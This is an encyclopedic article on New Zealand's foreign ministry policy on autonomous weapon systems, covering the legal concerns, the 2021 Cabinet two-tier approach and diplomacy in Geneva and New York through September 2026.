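# New Zealand's Foreign Ministry and its push for an autonomous weapons treaty

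## Autonomous weapons and New Zealand's position before 2021

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Governments have debated whether to ban or restrict such weapons since 2013, mostly at the United Nations in Geneva. New Zealand has sought a binding treaty on them since November 2021, and its Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade (MFAT) leads that policy. Before then, New Zealand attended the talks for eight years without a settled position, although its diplomats had helped to bring about several earlier weapons bans.

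### What the weapons are

The definition depends on whether a person chooses the target. The crew of an ordinary armed drone may sit thousands of kilometres away, but a person still chooses what to strike. For that reason, a Washington Post article of December 2021, carried by Thailand's The Nation, distinguished drones from autonomous weapons. The last human decision with an autonomous weapon is to activate it. Sensors and software then determine what it hits, and when and where.

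States have never agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025), written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, uses nearly the same wording as New Zealand. Campaigners prefer "fully autonomous weapons" or "killer robots", terms they use for a narrower class of systems that lack meaningful human control. A naval gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles fits the broader definition, but its crew may well have enough control over it to exclude it from the narrower one. In RNZ's *MPs urged to take strong stance on killer robots* (2019), Defence Minister Ron Mark wondered whether devices already on sale for killing introduced pests in New Zealand might also count.

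The Geneva talks use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems". MFAT explained in its *New Zealand submission to the Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2024) that New Zealand omits "lethal" because lethality is not a formal term in the law of armed conflict, and because the concern is any use of force, whether or not it kills.

### The legal worries

The law of armed conflict, or international humanitarian law (IHL), applies to every weapon, but it is unclear whether people can obey it when they use a machine that chooses its own targets.

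Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objects. It becomes illegal to attack soldiers once they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight, and recognising this takes close judgement. A commander who activated the weapon an hour earlier cannot make that judgement, so the weapon would have to detect the change itself. MFAT's submission leaves open whether any system will be able to do this.

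Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A truck might be a lawful target on an empty road but not beside a crowded market. The advantage also depends on the wider operation, and MFAT doubts that anyone can turn such a judgement into instructions for a computer. An attacker must also take feasible precautions to spare civilians, which is hard to do if nobody has properly weighed the harm.

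Autonomous weapons also raise a problem of accountability. The law works by holding people responsible for what they do in war, but a commander may not have foreseen what an autonomous system would attack. Human Rights Watch (2018) argued that blaming that commander would be legally difficult and often unfair. If nobody is held responsible for an unlawful killing, the rule against it becomes much weaker.

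Some states do not accept that these problems call for new law. *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020), a Human Rights Watch survey of national positions, reports that Australia has argued that autonomy could help armies to avoid civilian casualties. It also reports the Netherlands' view that meaningful human control at the programming stage, before deployment, is enough, and that a person need not control the selection of each target. The Dutch argument raises the central disagreement, over how far ahead of an attack a person can make a judgement that still counts as human control. That judgement can be made well ahead for a missile-defence gun on the open sea, but when a weapon searches a town for people, the facts may change within seconds. The legal objections are therefore much stronger for some autonomous weapons than for others, and they do not by themselves justify banning them all.

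### Two forums

Most of the diplomacy has taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which states add protocols on particular weapons. One protocol banned blinding lasers before any army had deployed them. When CCW members first met on autonomous weapons in May 2014, Michael Møller, then acting head of the UN's Geneva office, cited this ban as the example to follow (Aotearoa New Zealand Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2014).

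Blanchard and Goussac trace the talks to a 2013 report by Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, who urged national moratoriums. Experts met from 2014 to 2016. The CCW's Review Conference, a periodic meeting that can set new mandates, then established a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). The group is open to all CCW members, and other states, international bodies and campaigners can attend. According to MFAT's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* page, it meets in Geneva twice a year.

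The CCW decides by consensus, so a single state can block a result that all the others want. In August 2019 Russia and the United States again opposed negotiating a treaty, which they called "premature", and negotiations did not begin. The GGE did agree that year on 11 guiding principles. They affirm that IHL applies to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, but they leave open whether there should be a treaty. Members also agreed to seek results by the next Review Conference, in December 2021. Covid-19 then forced them to postpone their 2020 meetings.

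Every UN member has a vote in the General Assembly in New York, whereas the CCW had 126 parties in 2024, by MFAT's count. The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, decides by majority, so no country has a veto. The Assembly can commission a report, convene meetings or open treaty negotiations, but its disarmament resolutions are only recommendations, and a treaty binds only the states that join it.

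The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates weapons exports, went through both procedures. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus at the conference that was meant to conclude it. Supporters then took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within days by a large majority. New Zealand actively promoted the treaty.

### The humanitarian disarmament tradition

New Zealand officials describe their work on weapons as humanitarian disarmament, meaning arms control that starts from the harm weapons do to people. The country's reputation in the field began with its opposition to nuclear weapons. In 1973 New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice over nuclear tests in the Pacific. In the 1980s it barred nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships from its waters, and in 1987 it wrote its nuclear-free status into law. According to the Washington Post article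 in The Nation, the United States suspended New Zealand from their military alliance, and defence relations fully recovered only decades later.

The landmine and cluster munition bans are closer precedents for autonomous weapons. New Zealand belonged to the core group behind each ban, according to Human Rights Watch's *New Zealand sits out killer robots debate* (2015). In both cases governments first tried the CCW. Its members tightened the rules on landmines in 1996 but did not ban the weapons. Canada then invited willing states to negotiate separately, which produced the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997. When CCW members did not agree to negotiate on cluster munitions in 2006, Norway began a similar process. Wellington hosted one of its main conferences in February 2008, where states endorsed a draft as the basis for final negotiations. They adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin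 that May.

Leaving the consensus forum made these treaties possible because states that wanted a ban could write one without the consent of those that did not. Campaigners and the Red Cross supplied evidence from minefields and hospitals, and MFAT has since observed that progress on conventional weapons often came only after outsiders brought such evidence. The drawback was that the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Greece defended the CCW in 2013 on the ground that it included the main producers and users of cluster munitions, in a statement reproduced in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *More states speak out at UN* (2013).

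The nuclear ban followed the same route. On 21 October 2013 New Zealand's disarmament ambassador, Dell Higgie, delivered a *Joint Statement on the Humanitarian Consequences of Nuclear Weapons* to the First Committee. According to Article 36's *124 states sign on to humanitarian statement on nuclear weapons*, 124 states backed it. A UN conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by vote in 2017, New Zealand ratified it in 2018, and it took effect in January 2021. No nuclear-armed state has joined. The MFAT *New Zealand Disarmament and Arms Control Strategy 2024-2026* acknowledges the opposition to the treaty and defends it partly by arguing that it adds to the stigma against nuclear weapons.

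It is uncertain how far these precedents apply to autonomous weapons. Landmines had visible victims long before 1997, whereas calls to regulate autonomous weapons were at first based on predictions. Blanchard and Goussac suggest that the lack of public outrage may explain why governments responded with so little urgency.

### Eight years without a policy

In July 2013 Foreign Minister Murray McCully told Peace Movement Aotearoa, which coordinates the national campaign against autonomous weapons, in a letter that the government had no firm policy yet but would "develop national policy in this area". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *New Zealand experts weigh in* quotes the letter. That October New Zealand raised the subject at the UN for the first time, in a First Committee statement published by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The statement mentioned fully autonomous weapons once,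 as a reason for governments and civil society to keep working together.

At the first CCW meeting on autonomous weapons, in May 2014, Joseph Ballard, a New Zealand diplomat in Geneva, asked delegates to look beyond particular technologies to "the role that we as humans need to play" in decisions to use lethal force, according to the Aotearoa New Zealand Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. New Zealand identified human control as a subject for future legal and ethical work, and suggested also taking the issue to the Human Rights Council.

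By April 2015 New Zealand had gone quiet, describing itself at that month's meeting as being in "listening mode". Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, a New Zealander who coordinated the international Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, could think of no country with similar disarmament credentials that had been as silent, "except perhaps Belgium". She wondered whether its diplomats were overstretched. In 2011 the government had abolished the post of disarmament minister, which had existed for about 25 years, and called the disarmament ambassador back to Wellington, leaving one diplomat in Geneva to cover disarmament. In August 2015 McCully gave a different reason, saying New Zealand would form a position "in concert with other governments" once the weapons' impact was clearer and someone had drawn a line between automated and autonomous systems. New Zealand was unlikely to lead on the issue while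 it waited for others to define it, and Robert Patman of the University of Otago warned that there would be no treaty if governments were left to themselves.

Jacinda Ardern's government restored the ministerial post for disarmament in February 2018 and gave it to Winston Peters, the foreign minister and deputy prime minister. Ardern said the aim was to "ensure New Zealand's voice is heard" on disarmament. Campaigners quoted her that August in a release published as Scoop's *Killer robots*, because the government had still not produced its promised policy on autonomous weapons. The AI Forum of New Zealand, an industry body, supported them and had recommended that the country review its position and take a larger part in the movement for a treaty. Also in August, Austria, Brazil and Chile formally proposed negotiations on a treaty to guarantee meaningful human control. New Zealand did not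 comment. *UNGA73* (Higgie, 2018), the country's opening statement to the First Committee that October, covered nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, the arms trade and small arms, but not autonomous weapons.

New Zealand began to set out a position in 2019. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2019 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2019) lists it as a speaker at the GGE that March on the human element in the use of force and on policy options. According to Human Rights Watch (2019), New Zealand told the meeting that states could develop and use autonomous weapons as long as the weapons passed a legal review and were used lawfully. Peters took the same position in a letter to campaigners, writing that international law "already sets limits" and that New Zealand would use existing law to ensure "meaningful human control".

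On 2 May 2019 Wareham and MFAT officials briefed Parliament's foreign affairs committee. RNZ reported that the officials told MPs international law already implicitly banned these weapons and that New Zealand was pushing to make the ban explicit, though agreement on definitions was hard to reach. This seems to contradict what Human Rights Watch had heard in Geneva, but the two positions are consistent if existing law bans only the autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully and permits the rest. The push for an explicit rule was new but cautious. Newshub's *Winston Peters called upon to lead war against killer robots* (2019) reported that the ministry did not want to press too hard for a ban before it had the support of as many countries as possible. Wareham called the position "meek and timid, weak and insufficient".

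The weakest point of New Zealand's position before 2021 was its reliance on legal reviews. States must check that new weapons are lawful, but they share no common standard for doing so and need not publish the results. In 2024, MFAT itself judged such reviews necessary but insufficient for autonomous weapons.

### The verdict of 2020 and a new minister

In August 2020 Human Rights Watch published its review of the 97 countries that had spoken on autonomous weapons since 2013. Thirty had called for a ban, but New Zealand had not, and its entry relied largely on the 2013 statement and Peters's letter. Peace Movement Aotearoa called the country's stance "disappointingly weak". Seven years after McCully's letter there was no national policy. New Zealand had attended all eight CCW meetings without supporting the states that wanted new law, and MPs on the committee had urged a principled position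 to no effect. Peace Movement Aotearoa wanted a domestic ban and immediate treaty negotiations.

The critics were a small, closely connected group, all campaigning for a treaty. In their own survey, New Zealand was among the 67 of 97 countries that had not called for a ban, as were Australia and Canada. New Zealand's position looked weak mainly in comparison with its record on landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. But the campaigners were right that the government had promised a policy in 2013 and had not produced one.

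Peters's party lost all its seats in the October 2020 election, and Ardern gave the disarmament post to Phil Twyford, a Labour minister who had once run Oxfam New Zealand. Twyford was far blunter than his predecessors. When he announced the new policy in November 2021, he called the prospect of machines deciding to take human life "abhorrent and inconsistent with New Zealand's interests and values" (Newshub, *New Zealand Government pushes for international ban on 'killer robots'*, 2021). He wanted New Zealand to work with other countries towards new international law, possibly a treaty from the Geneva talks, and to stay open to other routes if they offered a better chance of progress.

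## The November 2021 policy: how it was made and what it says

Twyford took about a year to produce the policy that McCully had promised in 2013. Katy Donnelly, head of MFAT's disarmament unit, led the work, which for much of 2021 involved finding out what the public, companies, campaigners and the armed forces would accept. Cabinet committed New Zealand to seek a treaty, but one that would still let armed forces use many autonomous weapons.

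### The survey and the consultations

To inform the policy, MFAT commissioned the polling company Colmar Brunton to survey 2,000 New Zealanders, of whom 72% opposed the use of autonomous weapons in war. MFAT later told the UN that one of their main concerns was that such weapons would cross a moral line. According to Human Rights Watch, opponents outnumbered supporters in every gender, age, ethnic, location, income and education group. Among women, 81% opposed the weapons, compared with 62% of men.

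Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021) reports an Ipsos poll conducted in 28 countries in December 2020 for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. It found that 62% opposed autonomous weapons, 21% supported them and 17% were unsure. New Zealanders may be more hostile than most, though a ten-point gap between two separate polls is weak evidence. The 72% figure also concerns autonomous weapons in general, so it does not show whether people object to a gun that shoots down missiles, which is the kind of distinction Cabinet had to make.

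Twyford addressed a symposium of experts in April, gave speeches at universities and talked to New Zealand's main multilateral allies. In August he hosted a "Dialogue on Autonomous Weapons Systems and Human Control" at Parliament, with speakers from the New Zealand Red Cross, Human Rights Watch and other groups. He cited the survey, which had also found strong support for government action to ban or limit the weapons, but admitted that the policy was complicated to write. A Covid-19 outbreak soon moved the remaining events online, including a consultation with young people.

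In RNZ's *NZ could take a global lead in controlling the development* (2021), Jeremy Moses, Geoffrey Ford and Sian Troath of the University of Canterbury doubted that public opinion would move the government, citing military ties and money. The New Zealand Defence Force works with Australia and the United States, which were investing heavily in military robotics and AI. If New Zealand led a movement against such systems, its forces might lose their place in joint exercises. New Zealand companies and researchers also work on computer vision, robotics and swarms, which foreign armies might put into weapons. New Zealanders were already arguing about Rocket Lab, a US-owned company that launches American military payloads from the country.

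MFAT had consulted companies about the commercial effects of regulation. On 21 June Twyford and Donnelly met members of the AI Forum, the industry body that had backed a larger New Zealand role in 2018, at an evening event in Auckland. The invitation, Tech New Zealand's *Forming New Zealand's policy approach to autonomous weapons systems* (2021), warned that regulation could unintentionally harm innovation. The organisers asked firms whether rules might affect their own technology, which weapons the policy should cover and how much human control would be ethically acceptable. They also asked how to stop others from using New Zealand technology for harm, a risk that a policy aimed only at weapons makers would not address.

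On 10 December 2020 the Aotearoa New Zealand Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched a petition to Parliament called "Act Now on Killer Robots". In it, the campaign asked for a law against developing, producing or using lethal autonomous weapons in New Zealand, and for government support for negotiating a treaty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. The campaign presented the petition on 30 September 2021, but MPs did not hear its case until April 2022, when the policy was already public. Any influence the campaign had on the policy therefore came from its pressure on ministers and its part in the consultations. Cabinet accepted the case for a treaty, though it wanted a more permissive one, and did not take up the request for a law.

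### The decision

Cabinet's External Relations and Security Committee, with Ardern chairing, approved the policy on 16 November 2021. The full Cabinet confirms its committees' decisions, and MFAT's *Proactive Release* of Cabinet papers includes the full Cabinet's minute on autonomous weapons. Twyford announced the policy on 30 November, shortly before two CCW meetings in December.

The Canterbury academics had been too pessimistic about whether the government would act, but they had correctly identified what would limit it. In the announcement, which Inside Government republished in full, Twyford said that the Defence Force had taken part in the process. He promised that the policy would preserve "interoperability with key defence partners", meaning the ability of New Zealand's forces to operate with theirs, and leave technology companies free to pursue peaceful uses of AI. He also said the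 evidence suggested that no one was yet using fully autonomous weapons on the battlefield.

### What ministers agreed

The committee's minute, New Zealand Cabinet's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021), contains nine commitments, numbered 5.1 to 5.9. Ministers first agreed that the world urgently needs new rules on developing and using autonomous weapons (5.1), partly "to enable the realisation of their potential military benefits", an argument campaigners had not made. Just before this commitment, ministers noted that New Zealand's close military partners were pursuing these weapons. On this view, a treaty would protect people from the worst systems and give armed forces a settled legal basis for using the others.

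New Zealand would argue for a legally binding instrument (5.2). It would also support interim steps such as guidelines, declarations or norms, but "without prejudice to the future adoption of legally binding measures". It could therefore sign a voluntary declaration and still argue for a treaty.

The next three commitments set out what the treaty should contain. Ministers wanted "appropriately nuanced" prohibitions and controls, with different rules for different kinds of system (5.3). New Zealand would seek an express ban on autonomous weapons that are "not sufficiently predictable or controllable to meet legal or ethical requirements" (5.4). The explicit ban that officials had described to MPs in 2019 thus became official policy. For all other autonomous weapons, New Zealand would seek rules that ensure "sufficient human control or oversight" throughout the weapon's lifecycle (5.5). This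 is the two-tier approach, in which a treaty bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest.

The second tier is open to interpretation, largely because ministers did not define "sufficient" and accepted control "or" oversight. Someone who controls a weapon can change or stop what it does, while someone who oversees it may be able only to watch and report afterwards. The reference to the lifecycle also widens the range of people whose decisions could count, from the engineers who design and test a weapon to the crew who switch it on. A strict government could read 5.5 as requiring an operator who can intervene at any moment, but a lax one could perhaps satisfy it with careful testing and a supervisor.

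New Zealand would also support stronger weapons reviews (5.6). Peters had relied mainly on existing law. Cabinet kept the reviews but wanted specific rules alongside them. MFAT later gave a technical reason for this, saying that the way some autonomous functions work may leave a reviewer unable to assess reliably what the weapon would do on a given occasion.

The last three commitments are about diplomacy. New Zealand would seek a "forward-leaning mandate" for a renewed GGE at the Review Conference in December 2021 (5.7) and remain open to other opportunities (5.8). It would also try to take a leading role in building a coalition of states, experts and campaigners, working within the CCW and in "any other credible fora that emerge" (5.9). A "forward-leaning" mandate would not necessarily be one to negotiate a treaty, and ministers set no deadline after which New Zealand would give up on the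 Geneva talks. Even so, the commitment to recruit other countries was a change from six years earlier, when New Zealand had been in "listening mode".

### Why New Zealand does not want to ban them all

Cabinet's reasoning depends on the idea that autonomy comes in degrees. Ministers placed "existing acceptable systems" at one end of a spectrum and future weapons designed to operate completely outside human control at the other. They noted that the risks generally grow with autonomy. New Zealand's definition covers the whole range, so a ban on everything it covers would include defensive systems that navies have used for decades.

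In its 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, MFAT gave two reasons against a blanket ban. It said that autonomous weapons that meet ethical and legal requirements may have legitimate military benefits, and that a proposal to ban all of them would not be constructive or win broad support "at this time". The second reason depends on other governments' positions and could change if those positions did.

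The spectrum is a rough guide to risk, though, because the degree of autonomy matters less than what the weapon may attack, where it operates and what the people in charge can know about its effects. A gun that fires by itself at anything flying fast towards a ship is highly autonomous once switched on, but its task is narrow. A less autonomous drone, which identifies people and asks an operator to approve each strike, could do far more harm if the operator approves everything. Cabinet allowed for some of this by saying that risks "generally" rise with autonomy and by making predictability and control the test for a ban.

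### How officials sharpened the test

The 2021 wording left it unclear how predictable a weapon has to be. New Zealand's 2024 submission tied the test more closely to the law, seeking to ban autonomous weapons that "cannot comply with IHL", such as those whose behaviour users cannot foresee or control, and that fall short of the relevant ethical standards. Unpredictability, which had been the test itself in 2021, was now one way of failing a legal test. This is clearer because governments already have an agreed body of law to apply, although they disagree about how it applies to autonomous weapons.

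The ethical half of the test became less clear. Cabinet had written "legal *or* ethical requirements", so a weapon could fail on ethics alone. MFAT wrote of weapons that cannot comply with the law "and" fail to meet ethical requirements, which, read literally, would exempt a weapon that was lawful but unethical. MFAT probably didn't intend this, because elsewhere in the submission it says acceptable weapons meet both kinds of requirement. But when New Zealand restated its aim to the GGE after an April 2024 conference in Vienna, the test no longer included ethics. MFAT's *CCW Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* called for a ban on systems that cannot comply with IHL, "including those with effects that cannot be anticipated or controlled", and regulation "for those that can comply".

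The submission also makes a fuller case for having rules at all. MFAT argued that leaders might resort to force more readily if they had autonomous weapons, making wars more frequent and more intense. It thought it "almost certain" that the weapons would spread and that armed groups would eventually obtain them. Police forces in some countries might acquire them too, and authoritarian governments could use them against minorities. Human rights law, which also applies outside war, forbids arbitrary killing, and a machine's choice of target might be arbitrary or reflect biased data. MFAT also had a commercial concern, that the public might turn against AI in general if uncontrollable weapons did terrible damage.

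MFAT wanted any definition to be flexible and "technology-neutral", so that a treaty would focus on the effects and characteristics of weapons rather than on particular kinds of software or sensor. A treaty written around today's machine learning could miss whatever replaces it. But a general test is harder to apply to an actual weapon. Troath, in *Australia's pursuit of 'killer robots' could put the trans-Tasman alliance*, complained in 2022 that the policy's wording made it hard to tell which systems New Zealand wanted to ban or regulate.

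### A worked example: the Phalanx gun

The policy's two tiers can be applied to a weapon the navy already has. In June 2025 the New Zealand Defence Force, or NZDF (2025), answered an information request by naming the Phalanx Close-In Weapon System as the only autonomous weapon it used. The Phalanx has been in service for decades, and some navy ships carry it for point defence (defence of the ship itself). Placing it in either tier relies on a reading of the policy's wording, not an official classification.

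The Phalanx easily meets the definition. Once the crew switches it to automatic, its radar finds and tracks an incoming missile and the gun fires without anyone approving that target.

Whether a treaty should ban the gun is a separate question. Under the 2021 wording, officials would have to ask whether the gun is predictable and controllable enough to meet legal and ethical requirements. Under the later wording, they would ask whether the navy can use it in compliance with IHL. In practice, either test would require them to find out what the radar treats as a threat, how often it mistakes something harmless for one, whether the crew can see what the gun is tracking and stop it in time, and who decides to switch it to automatic and for how long.

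They would also need to know what else is within range. Far out at sea, with no other traffic, a crew can predict quite well what the gun will fire at. In a busy strait, with airliners overhead and fishing boats nearby, the crew would need much more confidence in the radar or have to keep the gun off automatic. So the same weapon could be lawful in one place and unlawful in another. The policy does not make clear whether a ban should apply to the weapon itself or to particular ways of using it, but the words "cannot comply" suggest that the ban is for weapons with no lawful use.

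A gun that a navy can use lawfully in at least some conditions would then belong in the regulated tier, which is probably where the Phalanx fits. Cabinet did not name any of its "existing acceptable systems", but an old, defensive weapon with a narrow task is an obvious candidate. Regulators would still have to decide what "sufficient human control or oversight" means on board. They might limit where and for how long the crew can leave the gun on automatic, or require someone to watch it, ready to switch it off. Troath's complaint therefore seems about half right, because the policy gives officials usable questions but no threshold for acceptable answers.

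### The campaigners' objections

Human Rights Watch welcomed the policy, credited Twyford with driving it and said that New Zealand had finally "come off the fence". It disagreed mainly about where to negotiate. It argued that after eight years of inconclusive talks, the CCW had "served its time as an incubator". It preferred a separate process like those for landmines and cluster munitions, with the General Assembly as another option. Cabinet's openness to other forums (5.8 and 5.9) partly meets this preference, although Geneva came first. Human Rights Watch also asked for a "plan of action", but the minute has no timetable.

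The Aotearoa New Zealand Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was also pleased. Its coordinator, Edwina Hughes, said the campaigners were "impressed" by the effort to get government agencies and the technology industry to agree. But the group's *NZ Killer Robots Policy Welcome At Critical Juncture* raised three objections.

Most fundamentally, the policy contains no ban on weapons that target people. The International Committee of the Red Cross and the international campaign both want such a ban, as well as one on weapons that people cannot meaningfully control. They think it is wrong for sensors and code to select a person to kill, however reliably they do it. The policy does not address this objection. Cabinet mentioned ethical requirements, but only as part of a test of predictability and control, and a machine that killed enemy soldiers lawfully and exactly as its users expected might well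 pass. In its 2024 submission, MFAT acknowledged concerns about dignity, including the dignity of combatants, and noted that views differ on the ethics of handing such decisions to algorithms. New Zealand could probably accept the campaign's ban without giving up the Phalanx, so long as the navy uses the gun only against missiles. The ban would be a greater constraint on weapons that New Zealand or its partners might want later.

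The campaign also objected that the policy did not mention national law. A treaty would take years to negotiate and bring into force, but Parliament could act at once. Human Rights Watch agreed, saying a law would strengthen the emerging norm against removing human control. The policy does not address this objection either, because all its commitments concern what New Zealand does abroad.

Parliament's foreign affairs committee went a little further in its November 2022 report on the petition. According to the Aotearoa New Zealand Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the MPs said that work on national legislation and guidelines should accompany the international effort, but they did not fully support the request for a law. The campaign harshly criticised the report, saying that every submission in favour of the petition, including one from the government's appointed disarmament advisers, had stressed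 the need for national action, and that in one section the MPs seemed to confuse search-and-rescue machines with weapons.

A law would be more complicated than the campaign implied. Banning all autonomous weapons as the government defines them would outlaw the Phalanx. A law that followed the two tiers would have to set the threshold that Cabinet left open. That may be one reason for a government to avoid legislating, but it is also a good argument for a law, because New Zealand could then show other countries a worked-out rule.

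The campaign's remaining objection was to interim steps such as voluntary guidelines and declarations, which it feared states seeking a military advantage would encourage in order to delay a treaty. Cabinet's answer was the words "without prejudice", and MFAT added in 2024 that non-binding measures could be steps towards a treaty or practical tools for carrying one out. When New Zealand endorsed a US-led declaration on military AI in early 2024, MFAT described it as an interim measure. New Zealand can therefore keep asking for a treaty, but another government could endorse the same declaration and argue that nothing more is needed.

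## How New Zealand pursues a treaty in Geneva and New York

The policy faced its first test two weeks after Twyford announced it, at the CCW's Sixth Review Conference in Geneva from 13 to 17 December 2021. Cabinet wanted New Zealand's diplomats to seek a "forward-leaning mandate" for the GGE there. In the five years since, New Zealand has pressed for a treaty in the CCW, in the General Assembly and at conferences hosted by other governments. Austria and Brazil usually organised these efforts, and New Zealand signed what they produced. It took its clearest steps towards leadership in 2025 and 2026.

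### Geneva from 2021 to 2025

CCW members set the GGE's mandate, which determines whether delegates have to negotiate a treaty or can spend years discussing and exchanging papers. In December 2021 members extended the discussions and seem to have done little more than that. They gave the group ten days of meetings in 2022 to consider proposals and work out possible measures by consensus.

In November 2023, members gave the GGE a more definite task, asking it to agree on "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", and to report to the next Review Conference at the end of 2026. A Dutch speech, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, calls this wording "a carefully crafted formula". Elements are the parts that a treaty would need, such as a description of the weapons, a list of bans, and rules on human control. The wording allowed the finished elements to become a treaty, a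 political declaration or a set of guidelines, which is probably why governments that opposed a treaty could accept the task.

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, compiled a "rolling text" from states' own proposals in 2024 for delegates to debate, and kept revising it. The GGE spent 30 days in formal session over three years, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026. In den Bosch said at that meeting that the text had moved delegates from political positions to legal, military and technical detail.

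New Zealand supported this work from the start. At the first session of 2024, its delegate said the two-tier approach, which had gained support the year before, would give the group a "head start", according to MFAT. At the second session, New Zealand urged others to make the most of the chair's draft and reminded them that members had hoped to finish before the end of 2025, a goal they later missed.

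In September 2025 Brazil read out a statement for 42 countries. Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) lists 39 CCW members, including New Zealand, and three observers, Kiribati, Samoa and Thailand. The 42 countries called the rolling text a "sufficient basis for negotiations" and proposed to settle any remaining disagreements during the negotiations. As long as the GGE had to resolve every disagreement before negotiations began, a government that disliked the idea of a treaty could prolong the discussion indefinitely.

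The British campaign group Article 36 pointed out in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* that France, Germany and 12 other NATO countries signed. The United Kingdom did not, and neither did Australia, Canada or the United States. New Zealand had taken a public position that none of its four closest intelligence partners shared, though Brazil led the initiative.

Other evidence also suggests that New Zealand was not among the main voices on the text. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (Automated Decision Research, 2026) counts speeches at the GGE's March 2026 session. Russia, Austria, Pakistan, the United States and Brazil each spoke at least ten times. New Zealand is not among the countries it names as speaking five times or more, although that list is one name short of the paper's own total. Speeches are a crude measure of influence, since much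 of the bargaining happens outside the formal sessions.

### The General Assembly

Austria led the work in New York, where the First Committee considered a resolution on autonomous weapons each year from 2023 to 2025. New Zealand's role changed from year to year.

| Year | What the resolution asked for | First Committee vote | New Zealand's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (78/241) | A report by the Secretary-General on the views of governments and others | 164 for, 5 against, 8 abstaining | Co-sponsor |
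| 2024 (79/62) | Open informal consultations in New York in 2025 | 161 for, 3 against, 13 abstaining | Supporter |
| 2025 | Completion of the GGE's elements, with a view to negotiations | 156 for, 5 against, 8 abstaining | "Main sponsor", in MFAT's words |

In MFAT's *2025 UNGA First Committee Cluster statement* (2025), New Zealand described itself as a main sponsor of the resolution, welcomed its support for the GGE and called for "effective multilateral rules and limits". A main sponsor is usually one of the smaller group of states that brings a draft forward, while a co-sponsor adds its name, often after others have written the text.

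The first two resolutions had modest but concrete results. Secretary-General António Guterres published the report in 2024, using submissions from New Zealand and others, and called for a treaty by 2026. The consultations opened on 12 May 2025, and Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) lists New Zealand among the speakers. None of the three resolutions opened treaty negotiations, though supporters clearly had the votes to do so if they had all wanted to. In a setback not visible in the vote totals, the United States, which had backed the first resolution, voted against the 2025 one, alongside Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel.

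New Zealand's interest in the Assembly is largely due to its wider membership, since about a third of UN members have not joined the CCW. Two of New Zealand's Pacific neighbours, Samoa and Kiribati, could associate themselves with Brazil's statement only as observers, but in New York they have the same vote as the United States. In November 2024, New Zealand's ambassador in Geneva, Lucy Duncan, told CCW members that the New York consultations would add "momentum and inclusivity" to the GGE's work, according to MFAT's *Meeting of High Contracting Parties to the UN Convention*.

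Blanchard and Goussac point out that choosing the GGE as the forum limits discussion to part of the law of armed conflict. At the Assembly in New York, governments can also discuss policing, human rights and the spread of weapons to armed groups, all of which MFAT had raised in its submission.

New Zealand has been careful to call the consultations "complementary" to the GGE. It has used the Assembly to put pressure on the Geneva talks and to bring in countries that have no seat there. It has used the majority vote more cautiously than supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty did in 2013, when they had the Assembly adopt a text that a consensus conference had failed to agree on.

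### Vienna and the regional meetings

Between UN sessions, governments that wanted a treaty held their own conferences. Austria hosted the largest in Vienna in April 2024. At such a meeting, the host writes a non-binding chair's summary that no government can veto, and other governments decide whether to endorse it. New Zealand endorsed the Vienna summary, which committed its supporters to work urgently for a legal instrument.

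Regional meetings on autonomous weapons began in 2023. The one nearest to New Zealand was in Manila that December, when the Philippines hosted governments from the Indo-Pacific. Early in 2024 New Zealand told the GGE that such conferences had created momentum and praised the "political leadership" of the countries that held them. New Zealand had itself hosted a conference in 2008 as part of the effort to ban cluster munitions.

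The conferences probably helped most by letting governments that rarely speak in Geneva work out a position. By September 2026, Automated Decision Research had counted 130 states that supported a binding instrument in general terms and 76 that wanted to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text. Seventy of those 76 belonged to the CCW, a majority of its 128 members.

### The text of September 2026

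The GGE agreed on its elements in the early hours of Saturday 5 September 2026. That week Brazil, working with Norway and Ireland, had delivered an updated statement on behalf of 47 countries, and the African members had made a similar appeal. Both groups wanted to use the text as a basis for negotiations.

In den Bosch called the result "monumental". Governments had finally agreed on a working description of lethal autonomous weapon systems, though not on a legal definition. They also accepted that people must exercise control and judgement over such weapons to comply with the law, and that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. The United States, which did not want a binding treaty, praised the description and the passages on human control.

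Agreement required major concessions. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. Ireland listed some of the elements of the chair's June draft that the final text omitted: the need for weapons to be predictable, reliable and traceable (so that investigators can reconstruct what a weapon did), the role of ethics, and new legal reviews after a weapon has changed. Norway regretted the loss of a rule requiring a human to authorise any major change to a weapon's mission or targets.

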